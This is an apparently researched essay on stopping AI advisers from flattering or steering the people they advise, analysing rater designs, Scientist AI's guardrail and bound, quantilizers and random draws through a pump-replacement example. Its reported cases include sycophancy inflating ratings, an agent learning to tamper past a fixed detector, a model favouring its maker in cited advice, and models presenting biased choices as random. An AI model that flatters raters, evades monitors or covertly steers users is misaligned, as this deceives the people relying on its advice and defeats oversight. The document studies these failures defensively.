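Uesato and colleagues call an action *self-aggrandizing* if taking it raises the ratings of that action in particular. They accept that such actions break their assumption, and that the assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect that the guarantee might survive if the system takes such actions rarely enough. In the flattery example, if receiving flattery raised only the ratings of flattering messages, by 0.5, the flattering message would average 0.5 + 0.5q, where q is the share of the adviser's messages that already flatter. It would beat 0.8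 only if that share were above 60%.

Advice has a worse problem, because a person has to read a message to rate it. In REALab, describing a push on a block doesn't move it, but a flattering message submitted for rating still flatters the rater. Suppose the flattering message deserves 0.5 and the helpful one 0.8, and reading the flattery makes the rater 0.5 more generous towards it. The flattering message then scores 1.0 and wins again, whatever the adviser delivered. Drawing the messages independently can't help, because the shift comes from reading the rated message. Flattery wins whenever the shift is larger than 0.3, the difference between what the two messages deserve.

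Real shifts are probably smaller than 0.5, but even a small shift can matter because training favors whichever message scores higher. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic one's, both when they imagined the conversation and when they had it live. They were also 13% more likely to say they would use the sycophantic model again. But *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that ratings rose from critical responses to neutral or mildly affirming ones, then fell when responses became openly sycophantic. An adviser trained on those ratings would learn mild flattery, which is harder to notice than open sycophancy.

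### Who should rate the message, and when

An adviser's makers can separate rating from delivery in several ways without the two-draw algorithm.

| Arrangement | Influence it removes | Influence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before delivery | Anything that happens after the listener receives the message | The message's effect on whoever rates it |
| A rater other than the listener | The listener's mood, gratitude and wish to justify a decision | The message's effect on an outsider |
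| A panel of outside raters | The quirks of any one rater | Weaknesses that the raters share |
| A frozen model as rater | Gradual change in the rater's standards | Fixed weaknesses that training can find |

Uesato and colleagues explain their method by comparing it with rating before delivery, in which a system describes a proposed action to a supervisor, who scores it before the system takes it. The action therefore cannot corrupt its own score. They consider this impractical because a person would have to be available at every step, whereas decoupling lets the supervisor answer later. Rating advice before delivery also requires a separate rater, because listeners can't rate advice they haven't received.

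When developers pay annotators to rate sample replies, no listener is involved, so no delivered message can affect the rating, and rating a different message adds little. It would matter more for thumbs-up ratings from users, like those OpenAI added before the GPT-4o update, because a user's mood and earlier decisions can affect them. But users would have to read the second message to rate it, so that message would be delivered too.

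Outsiders are harder to flatter because people who watch someone else receive a compliment often suspect a motive, but they still miss some of what experts notice. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared emotional-support replies written in the style of a friend and of a therapist. The friend-style replies more often endorsed the user's view and less often offered a different way of seeing the situation. Lay raters, by majority vote, caught only 60% of the endorsements that two experts both identified, and they rated the two styles about equally helpful.

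Asking outsiders to judge only one quality, such as relevance, may not work either. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had people rate transcripts of conversations with systems that recommend products. Their ratings of many separate qualities collapsed into one overall impression, a *halo effect*. An engineer may therefore call a message relevant because it is pleasant.

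Müller and colleagues recommend combining several raters. Averaging makes the ratings less noisy, but it doesn't change which message rates higher in the long run, because the panel's average has the same expected value as the rating of one randomly chosen rater. If flattery raises a message's rating from 0.5 to 1 for 40% of raters, the message averages 0.7 and ranks below one rated 0.8. If it does so for 70% of raters, the message averages 0.85 and ranks above it. If the panel's lowest rating were used instead, flattery would have to sway every rater, but one hostile rater could then cause a good message to be rejected.

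A frozen model's parameters no longer change, so the adviser's earlier messages can't shift its standards. But an adviser that trains against a fixed rater has unlimited time to find its weaknesses. The tampering detector in REALab was also fixed. It caught every tampering episode by a program that had not trained against it, but the program that had trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

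Byrnes returns to Christiano's idea in *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics* (2026). An AI that wants a high rating from its supervisor might brainwash the supervisor to get one. The supervisor would reject that plan now, so the AI should judge its plans by the supervisor's current standards. People sometimes do this too. Someone who admires an honest friend and takes pride in being honest will usually not trick that friend into thinking well of them, because they imagine the friend disapproving while they plan the trick.

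Byrnes sees two unsolved problems with building this. No person could inspect the millions of plans an AI considers, so a learned substitute has to inspect them, and it may judge them differently from the person it imitates. The substitute also knows only what the person knows, so it can't judge ideas the person wouldn't understand.

### Marking advice against an answer written without it

The problem with reading a message to rate it goes away if the rater never sees the message. An engineer could list the two most relevant of the six facts about the pump before a program compares the list with the adviser's message. The message gets one point for each match. Flattery doesn't raise the score, because the engineer never sees it.

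*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) develops this principle for markets in which an organisation pays several advisers, human or AI, for written advice. An adviser's report should influence the organisation's decision but not the "answer key" that determines that adviser's pay. Della Penna calls this separation *settlement factorization*. The organisation first reduces each report to an official record of its claims and evidence, leaving out unsupported persuasion, and uses all the records to make its decision. It then pays each adviser by comparing their record with a label. The label depends on the decision and on outside evidence, such as a hidden test or the other advisers' reports, but not directly on the adviser's own report.

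In practice some influence leaks through, for example if the evaluating model sees a summary that the adviser wrote. The leakage ε is the largest gap between the probability of any result under the actual label and under the ideal one. Honest advice remains the best choice if

m > D + 2Lε

Here m is how much more an honest report earns than a dishonest one under the ideal label, D is what the adviser could gain from the decision itself, and L is the difference between the highest and lowest payment. The leakage counts twice because it can lower the pay for honesty and raise the pay for dishonesty at the same time. The dishonest adviser does not need to control the evaluator. Half of the worst-case loss comes from *pandering*, which means telling an evaluator with a known bias what it prefers.

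Suppose m = 0.5, D = 0.2 and L = 1, and the adviser works for a pump seller. Honesty is guaranteed to be the adviser's best strategy if ε is below 0.15. At ε = 0.2 the right-hand side is 0.6, so the guarantee fails. The organisation can restore it by more than doubling all payments, which raises m in proportion but leaves D unchanged. Alternatively, it can use the ideal label for about a quarter of the reports, chosen at random so that the adviser can't predict which. At ε = 0.25 or above, higher payments don't help, because the gain from manipulation grows at least as fast as the reward for honesty.

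Della Penna also shows why paying everyone according to the shared decision works badly in a large group. In one model, 21 advisers each see a hidden yes-or-no fact correctly 70% of the time, and the decision follows the majority. One report rarely changes the majority, so an adviser gains at most about 3% of the maximum payment by being honest instead of lying. Paying each adviser for agreeing with the majority of the other 20 raises that gain to about 37%.

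These results are theorems, and Della Penna proposes experiments but reports none. The scheme doesn't prevent advisers from colluding, and one adviser who controls several accounts can write the reports that are supposed to come from others. Two prompts to the same model don't count as separate evaluators, since their answers can share the same biases.

Settlement factorization leaves the adviser's influence on the decision in place and counts the adviser's interest in it as D. The engineer's list comes closer to outcome-blind selection, because the score doesn't depend on what the manager does. But the engineer's own preference can still shape the list. The scoring also rewards agreement with the engineer, so an adviser that noticed a more important fact would lose a point for mentioning it. And the adviser is still free to choose among messages that match the list equally well.

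## Can the effects of answers be kept out of training altogether?

The engineer's list keeps the manager's reaction out of one score. LawZero, a Canadian nonprofit, wants to keep people's reactions out of training entirely. Its proposed system, Scientist AI, is built around the *Predictor*, a neural network that takes a statement about the world and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a 0.05 probability of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. The Predictor is the disinterested forecaster that Bengio and colleagues describe, and they give the full argument for it.

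### Training on a frozen record

Developers would first collect a dataset and freeze it, then train the Predictor to approximate the *Bayesian posterior*. The posterior is built from a very broad collection of causal models of the world. Each model gets a starting weight (the *prior*, which favours simple models), and the weights are then adjusted by how well each model explains the data. Suppose that, after this adjustment, one model of the pump has weight 0.8 and gives a 10% chance of failure this year, and another has weight 0.2 and gives a 60% chance. The posterior probability of failure is the weighted average, 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. The *loss*, the error score that training reduces, is zero only if the Predictor gives the posterior's answer to every question.

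Most of the data is text people wrote, and a system that learns to write like people may pick up their flattery and their goals. The dataset would therefore record each text as an event, such as "the manufacturer's 2024 brochure stated that the pump lasts ten years", without recording "the pump lasts ten years" as a fact. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements would enter as facts. While learning to explain the brochure, the Predictor must also assign a probability to its claim, so that users can later ask whether the pump lasts ten years. Bengio and colleagues list these steps as requirements but do not give an algorithm for converting the data.

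Their central rule is that training must not reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired consequences of deploying its answers. The rule covers the loss, the way training updates the network, and the choice among *checkpoints*, the versions of a network saved at different stages. Training on users' ratings breaks this rule. So does keeping the checkpoint whose published forecasts came true most often, which is how population-based training brought out the hidden incentive in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

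The Predictor is still allowed to forecast reactions, including the three probabilities in the pump example. Training treats the message as set from outside and penalises the Predictor for departing from the posterior's forecast, whichever decision that forecast supports.

### What consequence-invariance means

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition. Consider every possible complete history of the world. A *shuffle*, σ, rearranges these histories so that each one keeps its past and every event keeps its prior probability. For example, a shuffle might swap heads and tails for a fair coin that someone will toss next year. If y is the statement that the coin lands heads, σy is the statement that it lands tails. Write Q(y | x) for the Predictor's probability of y given x. The Predictor is *consequence-invariant* if, for every shuffle,

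Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

The loss is consequence-invariant if a Predictor and its shuffled version always score the same. The training process is consequence-invariant if, at every step, a move from one Predictor to another is exactly as likely as the corresponding move between their shuffled versions. The Bayesian posterior has the property because shuffling changes neither the prior nor the past, which the data belong to. A real network will usually lack it because its ordinary errors are uneven, so Bengio and colleagues require the property only of training.

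One of their examples shows what the definition rules out and what it allows. A marker starts at 0 on a line and moves one step left or right at a time. If a forecaster publishes a probability between 25% and 75% for a step to the right, that becomes the true probability. The forecaster could therefore steer the marker to +3 by announcing 75% whenever it is below 3 and 25% whenever it is above. A consequence-invariant Predictor cannot do this, because of the shuffle that swaps left and right. If it announces 75% at −1, it must announce 25% at +1, so it cannot push right from both places. The definition still allows these two forecasts, which together pull the marker towards 0.

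The protection thus depends on how many symmetries a situation has, which is a problem for advice. A shuffle cannot swap replacing a pump with waiting, because replacement costs money this year, waiting risks a stoppage, and past records show how often managers do each. The definition therefore gives little protection against a Predictor that favours replacement, and most of the protection for an adviser comes from the rule against rewarding a Predictor for bringing about a preferred future. Bengio and colleagues call the dependence on symmetries a critical caveat and do not analyse it. They argue that such rewards would violate the definition, but leave open whether a training process that obeys the rule must satisfy the definition.

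### The guardrail and the safety bound

Training might still produce a harmful Predictor by chance. Two things limit this risk in the design. The first is a *guardrail*, which uses the Predictor to check its own answers. The designers name a harmful event H, and before releasing an answer, the system computes

logit Q(H | answer released) − logit Q(H | answer withheld)

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), also called the log-odds. If the difference reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, and the chance that releasing this number leads to harm at 30%. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, the difference would be −0.85 + 4.60 = 3.75, and the user would get no prediction.

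The second is a theorem. Call a Predictor *dangerous* if, even behind the guardrail, deploying it raises the log-odds of H by more than a set amount compared with never answering. Now sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their loss. Bengio and colleagues prove that, at every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band among networks with random initial weights, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof is short because an average over bands cannot exceed the largest value in any band, but showing that R and C are both small is difficult.

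### Are dangerous Predictors rare?

The argument for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would gradually harm 100 healthy users. For this to happen, the Predictor would have to wrongly approve about 100 messages to each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of Predictors in a band made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

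They offer this as an illustration of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the number is tiny almost entirely because the calculation treats the errors as independent, and one flaw could cause all 10,000. If a Predictor had learned a great deal about the world but ignored the effect of releasing an answer, its two estimates of harm would be equal and the guardrail would release everything. Bengio and colleagues require training on questions about the effects of published answers, which would penalise this flaw. Nobody knows how common other shared flaws are, and they acknowledge that their estimate of rarity can fail if harmful errors lie in directions where a network can change a lot with little change in its loss.

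The theorem compares a trained network with random networks that have the same loss, and these would presumably be about as capable as the trained one. Bengio put it more reassuringly in an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, when he asked, "What evil can come from a randomly initialised neural net?" A commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 paper by Bengio's team that proposed Scientist AI, had already described drawing weights at random until the loss is low, and doubted that anyone thinks this is safer than training a network in the usual way.

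The theorem assumes that C exists and is finite. Consequence-invariance is the reason to think C is small, because nothing in the loss then steers training towards dangerous Predictors. Training could concentrate on them only if danger happened to correlate with something training does respond to, such as accuracy or coherence. Nobody can compute C or R directly, but researchers could train many networks and search narrow bands for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not establish it.

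### What the bound does not cover

Bengio and colleagues limit the theorem to harms that require many coordinated errors, or very large ones, and would hardly ever happen by chance. A single manager buying an unnecessary pump doesn't qualify, because this happens often and one bad forecast can cause it. Steering thousands of managers towards the same supplier might qualify. The bound therefore applies mainly to catastrophes and barely covers the ordinary steering in the pump example.

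The guardrail checks answers one at a time, so it can miss small effects that accumulate. Suppose it withholds any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by 0.05 or more, and an adviser sends 100 messages that each raise them by 0.04. If the effects add up, the log-odds rise by 4, which turns a 1% risk into about 36%. Bengio and colleagues say that developers must separately check or assume that a whole series of releases stays within the limit. Small effects accumulate in this way in Oberman's example of a driver who comes to rely on an assistant a little more each day.

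The theorem also measures harm by the posterior's own estimates, not by what really happens. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* criticises an earlier harm bound by Bengio and others because it holds only if the true theory of the world is among those the system considers, and verifying this for a system used everywhere amounts to solving the original safety problem. The new bound avoids this assumption by taking the posterior as its reference. The same difficulty returns in judging whether the posterior recognises the real hazards, which Bengio and colleagues treat as a separate, unsettled question.

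They also exclude deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, data that someone selected to steer the system, and several Predictors that influence one another. The last exclusion matters because two counterfactual oracles can each work as designed and still produce a self-fulfilling answer together.

### Could a goal arise without a reward?

A network might develop a goal as a by-product of learning to predict. Bengio and colleagues reply that the origin of a goal doesn't matter, because a goal such as getting pumps replaced can affect the world only by making answers differ from the posterior's. These differences raise the loss, and the pattern of differences that a harmful plan needs is rare. Bengio and colleagues also require training to give questions about harm a minimum weight, so that errors on them affect the loss. Even so, a few false forecasts among a great many questions would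 add very little to an average loss, so the argument is strongest for plans that need many errors.

In the discussion of the 2025 proposal, a critic raised the possibility that several internally consistent models of the world fit the data but give different answers. A very capable system might choose among them without anyone noticing. In the pump example, it could report 10% or 60% when both models are plausible. The posterior removes this choice because it averages the models' answers, weighted by their probabilities, and gives 20%. But a real network only approximates the posterior, so some freedom to choose remains.

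The same critic suggested that a model trained to predict deceptive agents might learn to apply the pattern to itself. In reply, a defender compared two extremes of training signal. Developers could train a system on a company's share price over several years, or on a signal that depends only on the system's outputs. Either could accidentally produce an agent, but the defender thought this much less likely in the second case. Both sides agreed that the proposal moves in a safer direction, and the critic mainly objected that the paper distinguished too sharply between agents and non-agents.

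### Knowledge that never reaches the answers

A network can contain information that its answers do not reflect. AI safety researchers call the problem of extracting this information *eliciting latent knowledge*. The Predictor would reason partly through written statements proposed by a component called the Explainer. The Predictor would assign a probability to each statement, and training would penalise probabilities that contradict one another. A misleading conclusion should then show up as a false or inconsistent step. Bengio and colleagues concede that the network could still hold beliefs that no statement expresses.

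In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that such a system may withhold knowledge but will not lie. This assurance is useful for a forecaster that answers one question at a time, but weaker for an adviser, because the valet could change the will by withholding information, without saying anything false.

### Does retraining restore the feedback?

The world changes, so developers will eventually want to train on newer data, some of which will describe what people did after reading the Predictor's answers. Bengio and colleagues allow these observations into a larger dataset for a later training run, where they count as ordinary history. The later Predictor learns, for example, that managers replaced their pumps after seeing a forecast of failure, but its score depends only on how well it explains this. Nothing in the first run rewards a Predictor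 for influencing the data used in the second.

The separation is clear when there are few training runs and each dataset stays fixed. It would be harder to maintain in a system that learns continuously. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that Scientist AI could use the industry's research on continual learning, but the paper's argument does not show what happens when runs are only hours apart. Developers could also reintroduce the feedback themselves by training several Predictors on frozen data and keeping the one that gets the most customers to return. Bengio and colleagues forbid this too, but enforcing the ban requires oversight of the company as well as the code.

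### Where selection comes back

Separate code, called the *scaffold*, asks the Predictor questions and decides whether users see the answers. The scaffold may use predicted consequences as long as its criteria are explicit and people can audit them.

As with the oracle that could announce 80% or 30%, several forecasts may each come true if published. A published probability q is consistent if

q = Q(y | x, the system publishes q)

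The 2025 proposal would have withheld forecasts that influence elections. In the 2026 design, the scaffold may choose among consistent answers, for instance by preferring the one with the lowest predicted harm. If no answer is consistent, it can publish one that is nearly consistent.

Suppose 80% and 30% are both consistent forecasts of the chance that the manager will replace the pump, and H is an injury in a breakdown. The scaffold would publish 80%, because that forecast makes replacement more likely. This is steering, so the whole system is not outcome-blind, even if the Predictor inside it is. Unlike with a chatbot trained on ratings, though, a person wrote the criterion down and others can object to it.

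A less careful scaffold could undo the design completely. For each of the 15 admissible messages, it could ask the Predictor how likely the manager is to replace the pump after reading it, then send the message with the highest probability. Every answer would be honest, but the system would act like the pump seller's adviser. LawZero itself plans to build agents from the Predictor by asking which actions would achieve a user's goal without causing harm. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* concludes that preventing such scaffolding takes a governance commitment, which no theorem about training can supply.

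The defender in the 2025 discussion argued that following an oracle's advice does not turn it into an agent, because its answers follow a criterion such as truth, which does not depend on how people will respond. The defender added that connecting the oracle to the world in a feedback loop might. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* describes a danger even without a loop, because a system asked how to cure cancer could list steps that include building an agent.

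According to the same critique, a system may be unable to learn cause and effect without acting. Bengio answers that it can learn from records of other people's actions and experiments. With advice, however, managers who received two facts in favor of replacing a pump may already have had worse pumps, so simply comparing their decisions with other managers' decisions could exaggerate the effect of the message. The guardrail needs the true effect, which may not be recoverable from the records unless somebody varied the messages independently of the pumps' condition.

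### From probabilities to prose

An adviser has to write text, but the Predictor only returns numbers. Bengio and colleagues note that one could in principle recover a language model from the Predictor by querying it for the probability of each possible next word in a text. But the resulting text would predict what some person would write, including that person's flattery and preferences, which converting the dataset was supposed to keep out of the answers.

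A separate text generator could write the messages instead of the Predictor. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview, describes a generator checked by a neutral estimator. If the generator is a chatbot trained on ratings and the Predictor serves only as a guardrail that vetoes harmful messages, this does little to limit steering. All 15 pump messages are true and none is likely to cause anything that designers would list as a catastrophe, so the guardrail passes every one and the chatbot chooses which to send. A generator trained separately might also learn which harmful messages the guardrail mistakenly accepts. Bengio proposes training both parts in one network and not optimising the generator where the guardrail is uncertain.

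The Predictor could do more if it ranked the facts. For each of the six, the scaffold could query it for the probability that a maintenance engineer would name that fact among the two most relevant, then send the top two in a fixed wording. Like the LCDT adviser that imitates an engineer, this adviser would be outcome-blind but would reproduce any bias that engineers have.

Another possibility is to show the manager the statements that the Explainer uses, which the system can return with a probability as the reasons for it. If the question is whether the pump will fail this year, these would probably include the vibration and the last inspection. They would not include the cheaper pump model coming out next year, which matters for the purchase but has no bearing on failure.

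### Prototypes so far

The evidence for Scientist AI is almost entirely theoretical. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper in July, proposes experiments to test its assumptions and reports no results. In the April interview, Bengio described two kinds of planned prototype. One is a small model, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, that LawZero would train from scratch and compare with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. The other is an existing large model that LawZero would train further with the new objective and the converted data. The second approach is much cheaper and gives a more capable system, but it loses the mathematical guarantee because the existing model has already learned to imitate people.

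LawZero hopes to show that deception falls during this further training and ability does not, but ability has proved difficult to measure. Bengio said that the benchmark scores of most open models dropped after a little further training on anything, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. A drop in a prototype's scores might therefore come from the new objective or from losing that close fit.

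## Does choosing at random among acceptable messages remove the steering?

An engineer's list and a guardrail both leave the adviser some choice of message, because several messages can match the list equally well and all 15 pump messages can pass the guardrail. A random draw is the simplest way to remove that choice.

### What approval leaves open

An online debate over Christiano's account of corrigibility was partly about how much freedom an approval-maximising AI has. A critic argued that an AI that maximises the approval it gets now must still settle a huge number of variables, many of them effects on the person. The critic compared this to keeping an infant alive in the wilderness under orders not to aim for any other effect on the infant. A defender replied that an instruction to choose the action with the highest expected rating leaves no freedom, because it specifies exactly what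 to maximise. The critic then restated the objection, arguing that several systems could all earn high ratings and still lead people to very different outcomes, through a series of suggestions that people would gladly accept one by one.

The defender's reply works only if one action has a higher rating than all the others. Suppose the maintenance engineer gives all 15 pump messages 8 out of 10, because all are true and relevant. The instruction then doesn't determine which message to send, so an adviser with even a slight preference for a new pump can send two facts that favor replacing the old one. Finer ratings would break the ties, but if the engineer's ratings vary by half a point from day to day, many of the differences would be noise.

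Some evidence suggests that current models use this kind of freedom. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for research papers relevant to choosing between an interesting job and a better-paid but duller one. One relevant paper argues that employees can reshape a dull job to make it more meaningful. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of responses when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. The other Claude models also favoured their maker, but OpenAI's models showed no such bias and Google's leaned slightly the other way.

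### Drawing one of the 15 messages

If a program outside the adviser picks one of the 15 admissible messages uniformly at random, the manager replaces the pump with probability 0.5, whether the adviser wants a new pump or wants to wait. LCDT uses this average only inside the adviser's calculation. With the random draw, it also holds for the messages that managers actually receive.

A random choice may still push a single manager hard. Six of the 15 messages favour only one side, so 40% of managers end up at 0.9 or 0.1, and two managers with identical pumps can get opposite advice. But nobody chose which manager got which message, and the pushes cancel on average.

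Choosing at random among acceptable messages removes the help along with the steering. With three facts on each side, the manager makes the better decision with probability 0.5, whether that is replacing the pump or waiting, which is no better than flipping a coin.

A random draw does better when the facts are uneven. With four facts for the better option and two against, six messages contain two facts for it, eight contain one for each side, and one contains two against it. The manager takes the better option with probability

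(6 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1) / 15 = 0.63

In general the probability is 0.1 + 0.8s, where s is the share of the facts that favour the option, so five facts out of six would give 0.77. The draw therefore reflects how many facts favour the option but not how important each one is, so a cracked casing would count for as much as next year's price list.

### Drawing only from the best messages

In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, a compromise between random choice and free choice. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, explains the method. A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution*, which gives each possible action a probability, such as how likely a person is to take it. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal and draws at random from the top fraction q.

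Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the main guarantee as a lemma. If D(a) is the base probability of action a and Q(a) the quantilizer's probability of taking it, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

The quantilizer discards actions outside the top fraction q and multiplies the probabilities of the rest by 1/q. No set of actions therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, and the expected amount of any harm the actions cause grows by at most the same factor. Taylor also proved that no other method under this limit serves the goal better, because giving the top actions as much probability as the limit allows serves the goal best.

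The table shows the pump adviser as a quantilizer that wants a new pump, with the 15 messages equally likely in the base distribution.

| q | Messages in the draw | Probability that the manager replaces the pump | Limit on the increase (1/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 10 | 0.62 | 1.5 |
| 1/3 | 5 | 0.74 | 3 |
| 1/5 | 3 | 0.90 | 5 |

At q = 1/5 the adviser steers as well as if it chose freely. The guarantee still holds, but it doesn't limit the steering here, because messages with two facts for replacing make up a fifth of the base distribution and the upper bound on their probability is five times that, or 1.

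*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of unsolved problems about AI systems that are part of the world they act on, compares quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The comparison suits rare disasters. If one message in a million would persuade the manager to switch off the plant's safety systems, a quantilizer with q = 1/5 sends such a message at most five times in a million. Ordinary steering is different because one-sided messages make up a large share of the options, and each is acceptable on its own.

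The adviser in the table ranks messages by the decision they lead to, so it isn't outcome-blind. A quantilizer that ranked messages by an engineer's view of their relevance would be outcome-blind at any q.

Carey also shows that a quantilizer is the best choice when the ranking may miss serious harms but not large benefits. If the ranking can miss unlimited benefits as well as unlimited harms, only copying the base distribution exactly (q = 1) guarantees anything. An adviser could easily run into this problem. Suppose engineers include a warning to switch off the power in 90% of their messages, and the adviser ranks messages by brevity. The shortest tenth might all lack the warning. At q = 1/10 the adviser would never send it. The bound permits this because 10% of the engineers' messages lack the warning, and ten times 10% is 100%.

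Carey's experiments gave programs flawed scores in three simple games, with mixed results. In one game, the score rewarded a hopping figure for leaning forward when the real aim was to stay up and move forward, and a program trained to maximise the score leaned until it fell over. Programs that imitated only the best-scoring human demonstrations did better on the real aim than the maximisers in all three games. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, and only when they copied the top 1%. They did somewhat worse than plain imitation in the other two, including the one game covered by the theoretical guarantee.

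Nobody has settled how to build a strong quantilizer. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, a proponent of a rival idea, risk-averse AI, said that how to train one is an open problem. With fifteen messages, a program can easily score them all and draw from the top five. But with q at one in a million, it would need about a million samples from the base distribution to find one message worth sending.

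### Counting the bits

Another way to limit the adviser is to reduce the number of messages it can choose from. Armstrong and O'Rourke's *low-bandwidth oracle* can give only answers from a list that people have already judged safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest building the list by estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only messages shorter than that.

A choice among N messages carries at most log₂ N bits of information, which is one bit for a yes-or-no answer and 3.9 bits for the 15 pump messages. A uniform random draw uses no bits of choice, while a quantilizer, which draws from the top fraction q, uses log₂(1/q) bits, or 2.3 bits at q = 1/5.

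The number of bits limits how much of the adviser's knowledge and planning can reach the listener through its choice. With 3.9 bits, an adviser can't pass on the design of a weapon or an argument composed for one manager's fears. But the number of bits doesn't limit how far each message moves the listener. If the list contained only two messages, one with two facts for replacing and one with two for waiting, the choice would carry one bit, and the adviser could still move the manager from 0.1 to 0.9. If the list contained 1,024 messages that all left the manager at 0.5, the choice could carry ten bits, but the adviser couldn't steer the manager.

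The low-bandwidth oracle isn't outcome-blind either. It earns its reward after people have read the answer, so it can gain by making the answer come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise using it for questions where publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. They think the worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes that outcome likely. "Will the manager replace the pump?" could be one of these, since a manager may read the answer as a recommendation.

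### Who writes the list?

Choosing at random among messages removes only the steering that happens after the list is drawn up. If the adviser may nominate three messages for the draw, it can nominate the three that contain two facts in favor of replacing. An engineer would find each message true and relevant, and the manager would be at 0.9 whichever one was drawn.

Even if the draw includes every pair of facts, somebody has to decide what counts as a fact. Suppose someone splits each of the three facts that favour replacing the pump into two, so that the vibration becomes "the pump vibrates more than in spring" and "the vibration has risen every month since". The list now has six facts for replacing and three for waiting. The probability of replacement rises from 0.5 to 0.1 + 0.8 × 6/9 = 0.63, although the manager's evidence has hardly changed.

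The test for which messages go on the list must also not depend on who the listener is. If the test were whether this manager will find a message convincing, a forecast of the manager's response would affect the selection before the random draw. A workable test might be whether a fact appears in the plant's records, bears on the cost or safety of one of the options, and doesn't repeat another fact on the list. An engineer could apply this test without knowing who the manager is.

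Quantilizers have the same weakness, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open where a trusted base distribution would come from. For the adviser, a natural source is the messages engineers usually send. If engineers send two facts for replacing 50% of the time, one fact for each side 40% of the time, and two facts for waiting 10% of the time, even drawing from the whole distribution (q = 1) leaves the manager at 0.66.

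### Who makes the draw?

Telling a language model to choose at random does not work, as Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) show in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52%. Asked for a coin flip, it gave heads 85% of the time. Five other model families also each picked one number disproportionately often. Large errors remained when they reworded the instruction or asked the model to reason step by step, although the model could list the right probabilities almost perfectly.

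Another method is to ask the model for a random string of characters and derive the choice from it. In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026), every model tested heavily favoured some characters and nearly ignored others, so a choice based directly on these strings is biased too.

A model's fondness for the number 42 would favour new pumps only if the messages happened to be numbered that way. However, a model's supposedly random choices can also follow its preferences. Betley and colleagues asked models to rate 100 leisure activities and then, in separate conversations, to pick between two of them at random for a group of friends. The more highly OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rated an activity, the more often it picked that activity, with a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. When given a clock that showed the time to a millionth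 of a second, the model consulted it in every response, but the correlation fell only to 0.53. Often the model read the clock first and then decided which readings would mean which activity. With a coin-flipping tool, where heads naturally stands for the first option, the correlation fell to 0.14.

Most models presented these choices as random. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting. The researchers could not fully rule out that the models were choosing what they thought best for the friends, which would still be steering. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of social bias, found that models that claimed to answer at random tended to pick the same person even when the options swapped places.

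Separate code therefore has to fix the numbering of the messages, then generate a random number, and then send the chosen message. The adviser must also be unable to reject a draw. If the pump seller's adviser may redraw once, it will do so whenever the message has two facts for waiting. This raises the probability of replacement from 0.5 to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. With unlimited redraws, the probability is 0.9 again.

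The wording also needs to be fixed before the draw, because an adviser that words the facts afterwards could slant them. In the job-offer experiment, Claude Fable 5 cited the paper on reshaping dull jobs more often when the offer came from Anthropic, and it also described the paper as a stronger reason to leave. Its descriptions averaged 60 out of 100 on a scale of support for leaving, compared with 53 otherwise.

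### What happens over many messages

An adviser that draws each message independently can't carry out a plan across messages, because it can't make Friday's message build on Monday's. Over several conversations, independent draws can even make up for the shortage of time in a single message. If the manager asks about the same pump five times and hears two of the six facts at random each time, each fact has a (2/3)⁵ = 0.13 chance of never being mentioned, so the manager hears 5.2 of the six facts on average.

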